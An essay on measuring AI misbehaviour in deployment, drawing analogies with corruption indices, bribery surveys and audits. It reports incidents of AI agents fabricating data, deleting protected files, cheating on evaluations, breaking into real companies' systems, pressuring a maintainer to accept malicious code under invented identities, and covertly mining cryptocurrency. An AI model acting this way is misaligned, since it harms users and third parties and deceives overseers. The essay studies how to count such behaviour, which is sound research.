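# Measuring AI misbehaviour in deployment: what corruption perception indices, bribery surveys and audits teach

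## Why hidden misconduct is hard to count

The World Bank defined corruption in 1997 as the abuse of public office for private gain. This covers officials who accept, solicit or extort bribes, and also those who give a cousin a job or pocket tax revenue without a bribe. Transparency International's *What is public sector corruption?* (2011) uses a broader definition, the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, and its examples include a chairman of Hyundai who embezzled company money. The definition affects the count. *Measuring corruption*, a teaching text from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, points out that a researcher who counts only exchanges of something tangible for a particular official favour will find less corruption than one who also counts the undue influence of party donors.

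Petty corruption is the everyday kind, in which a clerk, nurse or police officer wants money for a service that the citizen should get anyway. Grand corruption involves high-level power, large sums and serious harm, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In 1996, a court found two former South Korean presidents guilty in a case about payments from family-owned conglomerates that wanted unfair business advantages. The World Bank thought that petty corruption might cost as much in total as grand corruption, or more, even though grand corruption makes the headlines. The two also have to be measured differently. Pollsters can ask households about bribes to nurses and police officers, but few households ever deal with a minister, and UNODC warns that people who take part in a minister's scheme are unlikely to admit it even anonymously.

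Researchers who study AI systems face a similar problem. Many of these systems now work as agents, running commands, editing files and sending messages over many steps with little supervision. AI misbehaviour is an action that nobody asked an AI system to take and that breaks its user's or developer's instructions or rules. For example, a coding agent told to tidy up a project but leave one folder alone might delete that folder. An agent that fails to get the figures a user wants from a website might make them up and report that it copied them from the page. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of AI incidents, recounts a real case close to the second example, in which an OpenAI model in training failed to obtain a county's earnings data, then supplied nine values and attributed them to a chart on the site.

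Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, needs a separate count from misbehaviour by the system itself. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists both together. In one entry, a purported Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against roughly 30 targets. In another, a Claude model reportedly compromised a real company's systems during a security test, although no person had told it to. Error is a third category, since a model that gets a sum wrong has not broken an instruction. A Google DeepMind safety paper, summarised in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), similarly separates misuse by humans, misalignment (actions the programmers did not intend) and mistakes (accidental harm).

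Misbehaviour is hard to distinguish from error in practice. Lemieux and Abouzeid include a case in which an Anthropic employee's agent started several sub-agents and one of them deleted other running jobs, probably by accident. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, limits its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* to steps "clearly against the user's intention". That test is workable, but someone still has to judge what the agent understood at the time, and judgements change. In July 2026 Anthropic described three break-ins by its Claude models as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it called the same acts misaligned.

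Deployment is the use of a model for real work rather than testing, either by customers or inside the company that built it. Production traffic is the conversations and agent sessions that a deployed model handles.

### Five kinds of measure

Most crime is hidden, and corruption is better hidden than most. UNODC (2009) gives two reasons: the border between legal and illegal conduct is often unclear, and victims report corruption less readily than other offences because they are afraid or see no use in fighting an established practice. Official figures therefore reflect police and court activity more than the conduct of officials. Researchers have responded by using several methods to measure corruption.

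| Kind of measure | What it is | For corruption | For AI misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception index | A score built from beliefs about the amount of misconduct | Ratings of countries by experts and business people | Polls of the public or of experts about how AI behaves |
| Experience survey | Questions to a sample of people about what happened to them | Households or firms say whether an official wanted a bribe | Users say whether an AI system acted against their instructions |
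| Case count | A tally of known cases | Convictions, complaints to the police | Incident databases, company disclosures |
| Audit | An examination of a sample of real activity, picked without regard to suspicion, by someone able to find misconduct | Inspectors check the accounts and works of randomly drawn towns | Reviewers read a random sample of production traffic |
| Staged test | A situation that testers set up to see whether the subject misbehaves | Laboratory bribery games, undercover approaches to officials | Red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour |

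A perception index has the weakest connection to events. In *Measuring corruption through evidence vs perception*, Enrico Bisogno, who heads UNODC's statistics section, compares it to asking people how hot the weather is. An old person and a young one give different answers on the same day, and both answers are useful, though neither is a measurement of the temperature. The other four kinds of measure all start from something that somebody did or saw, and they differ in how much of that information is lost before it reaches the statistician.

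### From acts to recorded cases

Counting hidden misconduct starts with exposure, the number of occasions on which misconduct could have happened. UNODC cites a business survey in an African country in which almost 10 per cent of all firms had paid a bribe in the previous year. Among firms that had had any contact with a public official, the share was 34 per cent. Both figures cover the same bribes. They differ because only about three firms in ten had had contact with an official.

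The right exposure, or denominator, is harder to choose for AI. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three candidates for hospitals alone: every model output, every clinical decision that a model informed, and every patient encounter in which a model was active. Each would give a different rate for the same harms. For agents, task difficulty matters too. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. If most sessions involve simple requests, the rate per session could look reassuringly low even when the rate per hard task is substantial.

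The number of acts of misbehaviour is the number of occasions on which they could have happened (exposure) multiplied by the average number of acts per occasion (the true rate). Some of these acts then go uncounted.

Before misconduct can be counted, someone has to notice it. Anthropic's first search for break-ins, across roughly 141,000 test transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth because it skipped a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Whoever notices the misconduct must then report it, and a company that finds misbehaviour in its own model may prefer not to. Finally, whoever keeps the list must decide to include the case. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, but its catalogue includes only 18 incidents from those evaluations, the ones a quick review had marked as most interesting. METR was selective because it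 was collecting examples, not estimating a rate, but a reader who took 18 as the total would undercount the cheating by a factor of at least five.

Some entries, on the other hand, correspond to no misconduct at all. Firms that lose a contract allege bribery to save face, and governments bring invented charges against opponents. In AI work the usual source is the grader, the model or person that labels a transcript as showing misbehaviour or not, who will sometimes label an innocent one. Put together:

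**recorded cases = (exposure × true rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being recorded) + false cases**

The terms multiply because each chance applies only to the acts that got through the previous step. For example, the chance of being reported is the share of *noticed* acts that someone reports.

An invented example shows how the equation can affect a trend. A company's agent handles one million sessions in the first year and four million in the second. Between the two years, the company improves the model, which halves the true rate. Users also become a little more watchful and newspapers take an interest, so more reports come in, some of them mistaken.

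| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (sessions) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| True rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Acts of misbehaviour | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of being noticed | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of being reported | 10% | 12% |
| Chance of being recorded | 50% | 50% |
| Genuine recorded cases | 10 | 30 |
| False cases | 2 | 6 |
| **Recorded cases** | **12** | **36** |

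Recorded cases triple while the model becomes half as likely to misbehave. Adjusting for exposure only partly corrects the error, because recorded cases per million sessions fall by a quarter, from 12 to 9, while the true rate falls by half. The number of acts still doubles, which matters to the people affected, but whether there is more misbehaviour overall is a separate question from whether the model has improved. Santoro makes the general point that reported AI harms could double in a year because systems fail more often, reporting or detection improves, or deployment doubles.

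Corruption researchers have found the same problem with conviction counts. Heywood and Rose (2014) note in *Close but no Cigar*, a review of corruption measures, that a serious effort against corruption nearly always produces more convictions at first, which makes the country look worse. A corrupt government can look clean by not prosecuting its friends. UNODC goes further and says that the corruption journalists and police uncover may bear no stable relationship to the total. Trends in uncovered cases may therefore not show whether corruption is rising or falling.

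The other measures are attempts to remove particular terms. An experience survey asks the people affected directly, so it doesn't rely on police reports or official registers, though it still depends on those people having noticed the misconduct and telling the truth about it. An audit replaces chance discovery with a search. For example, engineers worked out what Indonesian village roads should have cost, and the economist Benjamin Olken compared the result with what the villages said they had spent. In a staged test, the testers create the occasions for misconduct themselves, so they know exactly how many there were, but they don't know how often such occasions come up in ordinary life.

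### How far the comparison with officials goes

Much of this also applies to models, which can conceal misconduct as officials can. Of the 44 incidents that METR had catalogued, 25 involved elements of both deception and overreach, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. In both fields, those who look for misconduct also have a stake in what they find. A government has reasons to want a low corruption figure, and the company that searches a model's transcripts usually also sells the model. Outsiders therefore depend on reports from insiders. Lemieux and Abouzeid concede that they cannot estimate how common such behaviour is, because their incidents are only those that someone observed and disclosed. METR likewise cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

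Bribery often goes unreported because both parties know about it and gain from staying silent. When an AI agent lies to a user, the user gains nothing and would probably complain if they knew. AI deception is therefore more likely to go uncounted because users don't notice it than because they choose not to report it.

The comparison with corruption fails in three places, two of which make AI misbehaviour easier to count. First, a model can be rerun from the same point. No one can put a customs officer back in the same situation 150 times to see how often they would act the same way, but Anthropic did the equivalent with transcripts of its models' break-ins. One model had shown apparent good judgement by calling off its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. In another case, the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model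 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next move, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

However, reruns only show how often a model misbehaves in a given situation, and the true rate also depends on how often that situation arises. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82 per cent of the time. At that rate, a situation like this would add fewer than one severely harmful act per million sessions if it arose once in a million sessions, and 82 if it arose once in ten thousand. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions arise in deployment.

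The second advantage is that a company can log every command an agent runs, along with the reasoning text the model produces beforehand, whereas officials do not write down their bribes. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No anti-corruption agency has ever had a comparable record to search. But the company holds the logs and a model did most of the reading, so detecting misconduct now depends on whether that model flags it.

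Misconduct is harder to count in models than in officials because a popular model acts in millions of places at once. A ministry employs thousands of people who make their own choices, so finding one who takes bribes is weak evidence about the rest. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training fixes, so a weakness in one copy is a weakness in all of them. An update can remove that weakness, or add a new one, everywhere on the same day. A rate of misconduct therefore applies to a particular version of a model in a particular setting, and may be out of date within months. It makes little sense to speak of a true rate for "AI" as one might for bribery in a country.

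### Tests that reach real systems

The division between test and deployment blurs when a test affects people outside it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had access because of a misconfiguration, and their instructions said they had none.

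These were intended as tests. Nobody was using the models for real work, and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. It is also unclear whether the models believed their surroundings were real, and AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was acting on the world. But the maintainer was a real person, and Claude entered the systems of real companies. Lemieux and Abouzeid classify Anthropic's cases as evaluation, noting that they affected third parties, and classify only one entry in their table as deployed.

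Such cases should be counted with real incidents when totalling harm, but kept with the tests when estimating a rate, because the cases and the occasions on which they could have occurred must come from the same setting. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, and that figure applies to hard security exercises with the safeguards off. Adding the ten to a tally of deployment incidents and dividing by production traffic would not give the rate for either setting.

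## Perceptions of corruption and of AI

The best-known perception index is the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which Transparency International started in 1995. The 2025 edition gives 182 countries and territories a score from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). *Perception vs. Experience* (Gutmann, Padovano and Voigt, 2019) notes that the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, allocates some of its grants by such scores, so an invalid index would send aid to the wrong places. The record of the CPI and similar indices also matters for AI, because collecting experts' opinions of AI companies is much easier than examining those companies' logs.

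### How Transparency International computes the index

Transparency International scores countries by averaging ratings made by other organisations. Its *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025 Short Methodology Note* lists 13 sources from 12 institutions. They include the World Economic Forum's survey of executives and ratings from the World Bank and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a company that sells assessments of country risk. A source qualifies if it rates many countries on one scale and repeats the ratings at least every two years. A country needs at least three sources to receive a score.

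The sources use different scales. The African Development Bank rates countries from 1 to 6, where 6 is best, and the Economist Intelligence Unit from 0 to 4, where 4 is worst. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025), written for the 2024 edition, sets out the conversion. The statisticians first reverse any scale that runs the wrong way, by multiplying its ratings by −1. They then work out how far each country stands from the source's average in a baseline year, and stretch the result to fit the index:

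**rescaled score = 45 + 20 × (country's rating − source's baseline mean) ÷ source's baseline standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are. The numbers 45 and 20 are the mean and standard deviation of the whole index in 2012, and keeping them fixed makes scores comparable from that year onwards. Scores below 0 become 0, and those above 100 become 100.

Some sources cover only part of the world, and a source that rated only rich countries would have an unusually clean average. To correct for this, the statisticians use the other sources to estimate the scores each partial source would have given the missing countries, and include those estimates in the baseline mean and standard deviation. They don't use the estimates to calculate a country's own score.

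Suppose that the Economist Intelligence Unit's reversed ratings have a baseline mean of −2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1 (both figures are invented). A country rated 1 becomes −1 after the reversal, and its rescaled score is about 67. If the analysts move its rating to 2 the next year, its rescaled score drops to about 49. The unit gives only whole numbers, so one point is the smallest change the analysts can make to a rating. For a country with eight sources, that change alone would lower the CPI score by about two points.

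The country's score is the simple average of its rescaled scores. The last step is a standard error, which depends on how much the sources disagree:

**standard error = √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)) × σ ÷ √n**

Here N is the total number of sources (13), n is the number that rate the country, and σ is the standard deviation of that country's rescaled scores. Transparency International adds and subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a 90 per cent interval. With eight sources and a standard deviation of 9, a country scoring 50 would have an interval of about 47 to 53.

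The first factor in the formula shrinks the standard error as more of the 13 sources rate a country. If all 13 did, the error would be zero however much they disagreed, though this can't happen in practice because some sources cover only one region. The interval therefore describes how far the score might have moved if the remaining sources had also rated the country, but it doesn't measure whether the sources are right.

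Many of the questions behind the ratings concern safeguards more than corruption. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, asks its experts in one source how far institutions prevent officeholders from abusing their positions, and in another how rigorously the authorities prosecute those who do. The African Development Bank's experts judge the accountability of the executive, public access to information and the capture of the state by narrow interests. Freedom House, a watchdog organisation, asks whether the public shows a high intolerance for corruption. A country that passed a good disclosure law could therefore gain points even if bribery had not fallen. Some ratings are also old, such as the Freedom House ratings in the 2025 index, which cover events in 2023.

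Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* accurately describes the Corruption Perceptions Index as a measure of how corrupt experts and businesspeople perceive each country's public sector to be. The index excludes, among other things, citizens' own experience, tax fraud, money laundering and all corruption in the private sector. The document also warns that small changes usually mean little, and the technical note adds that there are often few or no significant changes from one year to the next. The organisation's publicity is less careful. The press release for its *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) states that "Corruption is worsening globally", which is a claim about conduct, although the index measures only opinions.

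### What Indonesian villagers knew about their road

Testing beliefs about corruption requires a good independent measure of the corruption. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) uses one from 477 villages in East and Central Java that were building short roads of rock, sand and gravel with government money, typically for about $8,800. A village committee bought the materials, hired the workers and then filed accounts. Olken's engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to measure the materials used, while other surveyors collected prices from suppliers in nearby villages and asked workers about their pay. Some material is always lost during construction, such as sand that blows off the truck, so the team built four test roads to measure normal losses. With these losses taken into account, the accounts exceeded the estimated true cost by about 24 per cent on average.

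In the same villages, interviewers asked 3,691 adults how likely corruption was in the road project, on a scale from none to very high. About 64 per cent answered "none" and 9 per cent did not answer. Olken's interviews suggested that many of those who did not answer suspected corruption, so he counted them all with the people who reported some likelihood of it, for a total of 36 per cent.

Villagers were only slightly more likely to suspect corruption when more money was missing. If the missing share was 10 per cent higher (26.4 per cent instead of 24), the probability that a villager suspected any corruption was 0.3 percentage points higher, a proportional rise of 0.8 per cent on a base of 36 per cent.

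The villagers did know something specific about the road, because the relationship held after Olken controlled for what each person thought of the village head, the village parliament, the subdistrict staff and the President of Indonesia. Errors in the engineers' figures might have hidden a stronger relationship, so he used half of each road's samples to correct for errors in the other half, but the estimate rose only a little.

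A better explanation is that the committees hid the theft where villagers could not see it. A committee can steal by overstating either the price it paid per truckload of sand or the number of truckloads delivered. Villagers know what sand costs, and their suspicions followed inflated prices fairly well. But hardly anyone can tell how much sand is in a road by looking at it, and the link between suspicion and padded quantities was too weak to distinguish from chance. On average, the committees padded quantities by about 24 per cent and did not inflate prices. Olken thinks they may have deliberately chosen the method that was harder to detect.

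The answers also varied for reasons unconnected with the theft. Everyone in a village was judging the same road, so the road could not explain consistent differences between groups of villagers. Men and better-educated villagers were more likely to suspect corruption, while people who lived near the project or had a relative in charge of it were less likely to. A 10 per cent increase in years of schooling was associated with an increase of about 2 per cent in the probability of suspecting corruption, more than twice the effect of a 10 per cent increase in the missing money.

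A researcher who compared villages using only people's opinions would have wrongly concluded that ethnic diversity goes with more corruption. People in ethnically mixed villages perceived more corruption, which agrees with earlier cross-country studies that relied on perception indices, but the engineers found less money missing there. Perceived corruption was 0.65 to 1 standard deviation higher in the most mixed village in the sample than in a village with a single ethnic group, while missing money was about 0.73 lower.

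Olken suggests that distrust made people watchful. In the mixed villages, 36 per cent of people trusted their neighbours, compared with 52 per cent elsewhere, and attendance at the meetings where committees accounted for the money was 22 per cent higher. Only about one village in eleven counted as mixed, so this explanation is tentative. But it points to a general problem with perception measures, because people who believe misconduct is common can be led to prevent it. Villagers' opinions would also have shown little of the drop in missing money that government audits produced in the same villages.

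### What experts thought about bribery in Africa

The CPI relies on experts and executives, who might judge better than villagers do. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006), in *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?*, tested this in eight African countries. Household surveys recorded how often more than 35,000 people encountered petty bribery when dealing with officials. The researchers then questioned 350 experts on the same subject in a "mirror survey", to compare the experts' opinions with the households' experience item by item.

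The experts systematically overestimated how common bribery was, and their ranking of the countries did not correlate with the ranking from the households. Their errors were largest for the countries with the worst scores in international databases. They also greatly overestimated how much people tolerated corruption, and underestimated how much they cared about good governance. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud concluded that the experts shared a coherent but mistaken idea of how "Africa works", and that their political preferences affected how they ranked countries.

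The failure to rank the countries is weaker evidence than the overestimate. With only eight countries, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so a moderate relationship could go undetected. The overestimate is harder to attribute to chance because the errors consistently run in one direction.

The experts' answers did not match the households' experience, but they did match the international corruption indicators. Defenders of those indicators often point out that their sources agree with one another. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept that this agreement shows the sources are measuring something in common, but not that they are measuring the real level of corruption. Experts would also agree if they read the same newspapers and one another's reports. The CPI's standard error would then be smallest for the countries about which experts made the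 same mistake.

### What else moves perceptions

Eight countries may be unusual. *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?* (Donchev and Ujhelyi, 2013) compared three perception indices, including the CPI and the World Bank's, with an international crime survey. The survey included a question on whether any official had asked for or expected a bribe in the past year. The share who said yes ranged from 0.1 per cent in the United Kingdom to 36 per cent in Uganda.

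Experience of bribery predicted the World Bank's index well on its own, but the relationship mostly disappeared once Donchev and Ujhelyi controlled for income per head, religion, legal tradition, democratic history and natural resources. Even at the top of the range their data supported, the index would worsen by little more than a fifth of a standard deviation if an extra 10 per cent of the population encountered bribery. Latvians and Ukrainians, for example, reported almost the same amount of bribery, yet the index ranked Latvia 15 places cleaner. Donchev and Ujhelyi attribute most of the difference to Latvia's higher income, its Protestant minority and its smaller share of natural resources in exports.

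They found two more distortions. Large countries are perceived as more corrupt than small ones with the same rate of bribery, apparently because observers react to the number of corrupt acts rather than the share of people affected. Perceptions also respond less and less as bribery rises, so the indices distinguish clean countries from slightly less clean ones better than they distinguish corrupt countries from very corrupt ones.

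Nobody has to be foolish for this to happen. Donchev and Ujhelyi describe a rational person who combines what has happened to them with what they would expect of a country with this wealth and history:

**perceived corruption = w × own experience + (1 − w) × prior expectation**

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is small when one person's experience depends mostly on luck, and large when countries often differ from what their wealth and history suggest. Suppose people expect officials in a country like theirs to ask for two bribes a year, but officials in fact ask for none. If w is a quarter, each person's best estimate is 1.5 bribes a year. The average perception is then much too high, even though everyone has reasoned correctly from what they know.

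Gutmann and colleagues compared people's perceptions of corruption with their experience of it, using 184,018 responses from 109 countries to a survey that asked the same people about both. Personal experience had a robust effect on perceptions. But among people with the same experience, men, Protestants, high earners and people not in work perceived less corruption than others, and people perceived less of it in richer and faster-growing countries. If growth itself lowers perceived corruption, a recession could make a country look more corrupt even if its officials' behaviour didn't change.

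Men perceived less corruption than women in this worldwide sample, but more in the villages Olken studied. The biases seem to depend on the setting, so it is hard to correct an index for them with a standard adjustment.

### The case for perception indices

Some evidence supports the indices. Charron (2016) compared perceptions with experience in regions of 24 European countries and, according to Gutmann and colleagues, found a robust relationship between them. Gutmann and colleagues object that he averaged the answers over regions and countries, and that his data did not account for whether people had dealt with an official. Even if his result holds, one would expect perceptions to match experience best in Europe, since Donchev and Ujhelyi found that perceptions respond most where corruption is low.

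A more important defence is that the World Bank's index also covers grand corruption and the capture of the state by private interests, which household surveys can hardly measure. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud acknowledge this and therefore limit their comparison to petty bribery. If richer countries have fewer rigged contracts for the same number of petty bribes, an expert who rates Latvia as less corrupt than Ukraine may know of a difference that the crime survey missed.

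Donchev and Ujhelyi assume that a single number can express a country's corruption, and acknowledge that their method cannot rule out the alternative. They repeated the analysis using firms' reports of unofficial payments as a share of revenue and got much the same result. This weakens the defence somewhat, although a firm's routine payments are not grand corruption. They also note that World Bank researchers have replied to critics that the Bank's indicators are unlikely to reflect the politics of the experts who supply the ratings. However, politics did affect the answers of Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's experts.

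But the defence relies on experts most where nobody can check them. Experts may well know more than households about stolen contracts, but the experts in Africa did badly on petty bribery, where a check was possible. The CPI seems reasonable for broad contrasts, such as between Denmark and a country near the bottom of the list. It is a poor guide to whether corruption rose last year or whether a reform worked, and Olken's mixed villages show that it can also mislead about causes.

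### Opinion polls about AI

Polls about AI are an even less direct measure of conduct. Whether people worry about AI, or trust the companies that make it, matters to a legislature, but their answers combine feelings about jobs, fake images, misuse and distant catastrophe with opinions of the assistant on their phone. In Donchev and Ujhelyi's terms, the weight on experience must be small, since many respondents have never given an agent the kind of long task in which it might break an instruction. Their answers rest mainly on what they expect of AI, and a widely reported incident could change that in a week while the true rate of misbehaviour stayed the same. A model could also become much better at deceiving its users without affecting the polls.

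A better poll could follow Olken's survey, in which only 14 per cent of respondents thought there was no corruption involving the President, compared with 64 per cent for the road in their own village. The poll could ask about AI in general and then about the product the person used last week, using the first answer to adjust for the person's general suspicion. The second answer would still depend on what users can see. A user will probably notice that an agent has deleted a folder, but probably won't notice that it skipped tests it reported running, just as a villager looking at a finished road probably won't notice corruption in its construction.

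### Expert grades of AI companies

The closest AI equivalent of the CPI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card whose summer edition grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to put on each indicator. A domain's score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

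The table shows the overall scores, the grades for the Current Harms domain, and some of the test results that the reviewers saw for that domain. The tests come from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. One of them, MASK, measures how readily a model lies under pressure. Lower test scores are better.

| Company | Overall score | Current Harms grade | Average over safety tests | Lying under pressure (MASK) |
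|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34.8 | 17.1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 42.3 | 9.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | not available | not available |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | 54.5 | 15.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | 56.3 | 38.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 60.2 | 32.6 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 69.3 | 58.6 |

The grades do not follow the one column that directly concerns lying. Z.ai's model did slightly better on it than Anthropic's and far better than Google DeepMind's, but Z.ai's overall score is less than half of Google DeepMind's. The grades can still be right, because most of the 37 indicators concern what a company has written, promised or set up, such as a safety framework, a whistleblower policy, a bug bounty or a position on legislation. These indicators resemble the CPI sources that cover disclosure laws and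 prosecutions. A company whose model seldom lies can still have poor safeguards, and it should score lower for them on an index of corporate responsibility.

Very little of the evidence comes from observing AI behaviour in use. The benchmarks are tests, and the indicator that comes closest covers major safety incidents and companies' responses to them. Most of the incidents on its evidence sheet are not AI misbehaviour. Anthropic's entry includes the espionage campaign in which people misused Claude Code. The entries for DeepSeek and Mistral concern a database left open to the internet and attacks by outside hackers. xAI's entry describes its chatbot Grok producing enormous numbers of sexualised images of real people, largely at users' request. Several entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are lawsuits alleging that a chatbot encouraged someone to take their own life. If the allegations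 are true, some of those conversations probably broke the developer's rules, but no court had ruled on the facts of the claims the sheet summarises.

The clearest case of AI misbehaviour in the source material happened during training. An experimental Alibaba agent called ROME, without being told to, probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and the company's researchers described it in their own paper.

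News coverage can change a grade for reasons that have little to do with how often a model misbehaves. xAI's model had a better average than Google DeepMind's on the safety tests, but xAI failed the Current Harms domain while Google DeepMind received a C. The reviewers cited the reports about Grok's images. They had good reason to count those harms, which were serious, but the sheet lists publicly reported incidents without showing how much each model is used. A company with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more news stories and lawsuits than a small one whose model misbehaves equally often, much as large countries look more corrupt than small ones.

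Candour can raise or lower a company's grade. Alibaba disclosed the ROME episode, which gave it an entry that a more secretive company would have avoided. Some reviewers also gave it credit for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which effect was larger. Openness also counts directly towards the grade, because one of the six domains is Information Sharing, where even answering the institute's own questionnaire is an indicator. If a company raised its grade in that domain from D to B without changing its models, its overall score would rise by a third of a point, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

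The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It also expects benchmarks and documented incidents to understate the extent of harm.

Small differences in score and recent changes in rank deserve little attention. The institute publishes no equivalent of the CPI's confidence interval, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is due to chance. Since the previous edition, the institute has added a reviewer and two indicators, one on incidents and one on military use. The incident indicator may explain part of xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. The evidence also predates Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

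The argument from grand corruption also applies to AI. A tally of everyday misbehaviour would be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, and experts who read a company's plans may see weaknesses that have not yet caused any harm, so it is fair to ask for their opinion. Researchers could test separately whether that opinion also tracks how often models misbehave.

### A forecasting test for AI experts

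Researchers could adapt Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's mirror survey to AI by asking experts to forecast measured rates of misbehaviour before the rates are published, and then comparing the forecasts with the results.

The first requirement is a set of measurements that exist or soon will, and that the experts cannot have seen. For example, several companies might agree to have reviewers read random samples of agent sessions from production traffic and count those in which the agent took a prohibited action or lied about its work. The question put to the experts must state the model version, period, kind of session, definition of misbehaviour and grader. Otherwise an expert who imagines only hard coding tasks and one who imagines every chat will give different answers even if they agree about the model.

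Each expert would give a best estimate for each model, a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten, and a ranking of the models. Ideally, the experts would come from several groups, such as company staff, academic researchers, policy specialists and ordinary heavy users. The researchers also need a mechanical forecast to compare with the experts' estimates. The simplest is that each new model will misbehave at the same rate as the company's previous one.

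Three scores would then separate different kinds of error. The first is the typical ratio of forecast to result. If reviewers find misbehaviour in 1 session in 2,000 and the typical expert forecasts 1 in 200, the experts are too pessimistic by a factor of ten. Ratios are more suitable than differences because misbehaviour rates could vary a thousandfold between settings. The second score is the rank correlation between forecasts and results. Experts who were ten times too pessimistic about every model could still rank the models perfectly. Their forecasts would then help a customer choose between products, but not a regulator who needs to know how common misbehaviour is. The third score is the share of results that fall inside the experts' ranges. If the ranges should contain 90 per cent of results but contain only about half, the experts are overconfident.

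Researchers could measure the effects of news and candour within the test by randomly dividing the experts into three groups. One group would see only a technical description of each model, a second would also see recent press coverage, and a third would see the company's own account of its failures. If the third group became more pessimistic about the companies that admitted most, without becoming more accurate, this would show that experts penalise candour. Hiding the companies' names from some experts would show how much reputation affects their forecasts.

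Eight or nine models would be too few, because only a very strong rank correlation could then be distinguished from chance. The comparison across eight African countries has the same weakness. The researchers could get more results by treating each combination of model and task (such as coding, web research or customer service) as a separate item, though results for the same model would not be fully independent. They would also need to check the grader, since an expert's correct predictions of a faulty grader's output would not be evidence about misbehaviour.

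A good result would justify more confidence in expert opinion about the kinds of misbehaviour that reviewers can find in a sample of ordinary sessions. Severe acts that occur once in ten million sessions would almost never appear in such a sample, so the test could not show whether experts judge them well. Expert grades for those acts would remain as hard to check as opinions about grand corruption.

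## Bribery surveys and user reports of AI misbehaviour

Researchers who distrust opinions about corruption can instead ask people about their own experiences of it. For Transparency International's *Global Corruption Barometer*, interviewers spoke to 162,136 adults in 119 countries and territories between March 2014 and January 2017. National surveys cover a single country in more detail. Nigeria's statistics bureau ran one with UNODC in 2016, 2019 and 2023, and the 2023 round shows how to calculate a bribery rate from household interviews.

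### From interviews to a rate

A bribery survey needs a random sample, because people with a grievance would otherwise be more likely to take part. According to UNODC's *Corruption in Nigeria* (2024), statisticians drew 60 small census areas in each of the country's 36 states and its capital territory, then 15 households in each area and one adult in each household. Interviewers had to visit at least three times before giving up on anyone. They completed 33,035 interviews, and an outside firm went back to some respondents and repeated the main questions.

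In the 12 months before the survey, 56 per cent of adults had dealt with at least one public official. Of those, 27 per cent had paid a bribe, and 34 per cent had either paid one or refused a request. The share who had paid a bribe falls to about 15 per cent when it is calculated over all adults, including those whom no official had a chance to ask.

Asking separately about contact with officials also helps to explain trends. UNODC estimates that Nigerians paid 117 million bribes in 2019 and 87 million in 2023, a fall of about a quarter. But among people who had dealt with officials, the share who paid fell only from 29 to 27 per cent. Contact fell more, from 63 to 56 per cent of adults, and UNODC thinks this probably explains the lower total, since the government had moved some services online. A count of complaints would have risen over the same period, because the share of bribe-payers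 who told an authority rose from 3.6 to 8.6 per cent.

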